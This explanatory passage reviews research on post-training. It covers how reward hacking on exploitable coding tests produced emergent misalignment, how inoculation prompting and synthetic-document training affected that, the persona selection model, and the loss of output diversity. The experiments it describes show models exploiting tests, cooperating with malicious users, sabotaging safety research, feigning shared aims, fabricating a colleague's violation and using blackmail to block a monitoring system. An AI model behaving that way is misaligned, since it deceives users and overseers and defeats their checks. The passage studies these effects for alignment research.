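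The models then trained on programming tasks where these exploits worked, and learned to use them. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, they also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research, and pretend to share their developers' aims, none of which the reward had encouraged. Broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

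MacDiarmid and colleagues mostly stopped the spread by adding a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat on the tests, but they didn't become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained for 24 GRPO steps on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so that a correct program would fail and only an exploit could pass. They then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would fabricate a violation by a colleague or use blackmail to block a new monitoring system.

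Models that learned the exploits became more misaligned, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in different runs, while models that never learned them did not. With an inoculation prompt, models that learned the exploits scored about the same as models that hadn't. The reward was the same with and without this prompt, so the reward alone can't explain why learning the exploits made models more misaligned.

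In another replication, which used different open models, reward hacking led to broad misalignment only inconsistently. Jose and Stastny note that the replication also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

#### Changing the association beforehand

An inoculation prompt has to be present during reward training. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could get the same protection earlier by changing what a model believes about reward hacking. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards, the model spoke of reward hacking more favourably, even in debates and under adversarial prompts, and rated its own exploits more highly.

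Yet when this model learned to exploit the tests, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their favourable tone, strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. The documents had already raised the model's score on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning raised overall misalignment much further. Tice and colleagues similarly found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

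A second experiment gave the clearest evidence that earlier associations affect what a reward teaches. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. The original model seemed to have no such association, since learning to exploit tests barely changed its answers to ethical questions. Training on the documents alone didn't change them much either. But when the model trained on the documents and then learned the exploits, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often, although no reward depended on its ethics.

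So documents could create a new association that later affected the results of reward training, but they couldn't remove an old one. Both experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and larger or better-designed document sets might work differently.

Reward training can improve a model's values as well as damage them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the areas they trained on.

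### Characters learned in pretraining

One explanation for these results is that during pretraining a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters, and post-training changes which of them it imitates as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view and the evidence for it. On this view, training an assistant to write insecure code that nobody asked for should make the model resemble the kind of character who would do that, such as a malicious one.

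The formula for KL-penalised reward training shows how this could work. Suppose the starting policy is a mixture of characters, where character $z$ has weight $p(z)$ and exploits a test with probability $q_z$. If an exploit earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the optimal policy gives each character a weight proportional to

$$p(z)\,\big[1+q_z\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big].$$

Suppose a helpful character has a weight of 99% and exploits tests 2% of the time, while a malicious character has a weight of 1% and exploits them 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$, the malicious character's weight rises to about 18%. If an inoculation prompt makes both characters exploit tests 80% of the time, the reward gives neither an advantage, and the malicious character's weight stays at 1%.

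This calculation covers only the training prompt. The malicious character will appear on other prompts only if the same weights determine the character there, which is the main assumption of the persona selection model.

The example also fits a finding by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in *Inoculation Prompting*. Prompts that were better at producing the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning were also better at preventing the model from learning it as a general habit. However, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest an explanation that doesn't require characters. If a prompt already makes a behaviour likely, training on that behaviour may change the model as a whole less. In one of their tests, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish.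 When that prompt was removed after training, the model answered in capitals but in English.

#### Evidence from inside the network

The internal activity of language models provides more direct evidence. Marks and colleagues cite work by Miles Wang and colleagues on versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. One pattern of activity had become stronger in these versions. Strengthening it further increased the misbehaviour, while weakening it had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In other models, a pattern associated with the assistant existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

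These results suggest that post-training reuses what a model has learned about characters. They may overstate the amount of reuse, because researchers might more easily recognise patterns from human text than patterns that reinforcement learning has created.

Some behaviour is harder to explain by a change in the assistant character alone. In one test, the user described a coin toss that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to prefer and one it tended to avoid. When made to continue the user's message, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected what the model wrote in the user's turn as well.

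#### Could long reward training go further?

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters, as AlphaGo Zero showed by learning without human games. Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning could similarly give a language model goals that don't belong to any character it learned in pretraining, and that this becomes more likely as the amount of reinforcement learning increases.

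They also describe an intermediate case in which a developer rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to switch to a different character whenever a user seems bored. The whole system could then behave as if it wanted attention, even if none of the characters did.

The counterargument is that a network can usually reuse characters it has already learned more easily than it can learn goal-directed behaviour from scratch. This should hold best when the rewarded behaviour is something a person might do. The argument is less convincing for tasks unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings.

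Marks and colleagues say their model didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this. The inoculation experiments don't settle the question either, because Jose and Stastny's reward stage lasted only 24 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Less varied answers

Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 lost at each stage.

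They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including maths, summarisation and story writing. To compare meanings, they used a neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured the average distance between the lists. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| Training route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
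|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning from the base model) | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of variety came from SFT, probably because its 2.3 million demonstrations came from only two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources, but DPO then removed much of that gain. Preference tuning can therefore narrow a model considerably, but its effect depends on how much variety remains after imitation.

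Turning off the Think model's reasoning didn't make its final answers more varied, so the loss of variety wasn't just a result of reasoning before answering. The method samples every model at a fairly low temperature of 0.6, which probably understates how varied the base model would normally be.

#### What the variety was worth

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the decline remained on the HumanEval programming benchmark, about 60% on maths, and 83% on instruction following.

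The loss of variety matters when developers take several answers and choose the most common one. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, but its answers were also so similar that voting could change little. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

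Post-training reduced the effective number of different stories among 16 answers from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an automatic judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Trading variety for quality may be a poor choice on questions about contested values, where the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. But the measure can't show which viewpoints disappeared or whether the remaining answers still differed in substance.

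RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety partly because it changed less. Its stories were no better than the base model's, and its versions scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K. Each version also trained on a limited kind of reward, so its training didn't cover many of the 15 tasks. Its 93% average is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that reward training from a base model can reduce the range of problems the model solves.

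### Starting from a base or an instruct model

If variety is the main concern, these results favour starting reinforcement learning from the base model, or from an SFT checkpoint trained on demonstrations from many sources. A released instruct model has usually lost much of its variety, and OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage restored little or none of it.

The choice of starting model is harder when the concern is values. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training made the ordinary model somewhat better behaved, which favours starting from a post-trained model. But reward hacking can still make a well-behaved model broadly misaligned, as it did with the released instruct model that Jose and Stastny started from.

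Instruction tuning could limit this spread or make it worse. In the two-character example, suppose tuning lowers the malicious character's weight from 1% to 0.1%, and lowers the rate at which the helpful character exploits tests from 2% to 0.1%. Reward training would then raise the malicious character's weight to about 4%, compared with 18% without the tuning. The final weight is lower, but it has increased about 40-fold instead of 18-fold, because an exploit is now much stronger evidence of malice. With other numbers, the tuned model could end up worse than the untuned one.

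None of these experiments compares the two starting points directly. Tice and colleagues tested base models and their post-trained versions, but did not apply reinforcement learning to either. Jose and Stastny used only an instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues compared reward training with and without earlier tuning, but they measured variety and quality, not whether models deceived people or sabotaged work.

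A direct test would give the same exploitable tasks to a base model, its SFT checkpoint and its released instruct version. The base model might need a short prompt or a few examples to attempt the tasks. Researchers would train all three until they used the exploits equally often, then measure their behaviour on unrelated tasks. Questioning the models beforehand wouldn't be enough, because Jose and Stastny's document-trained model gave the intended answers about reward hacking and still became more misaligned than the original.
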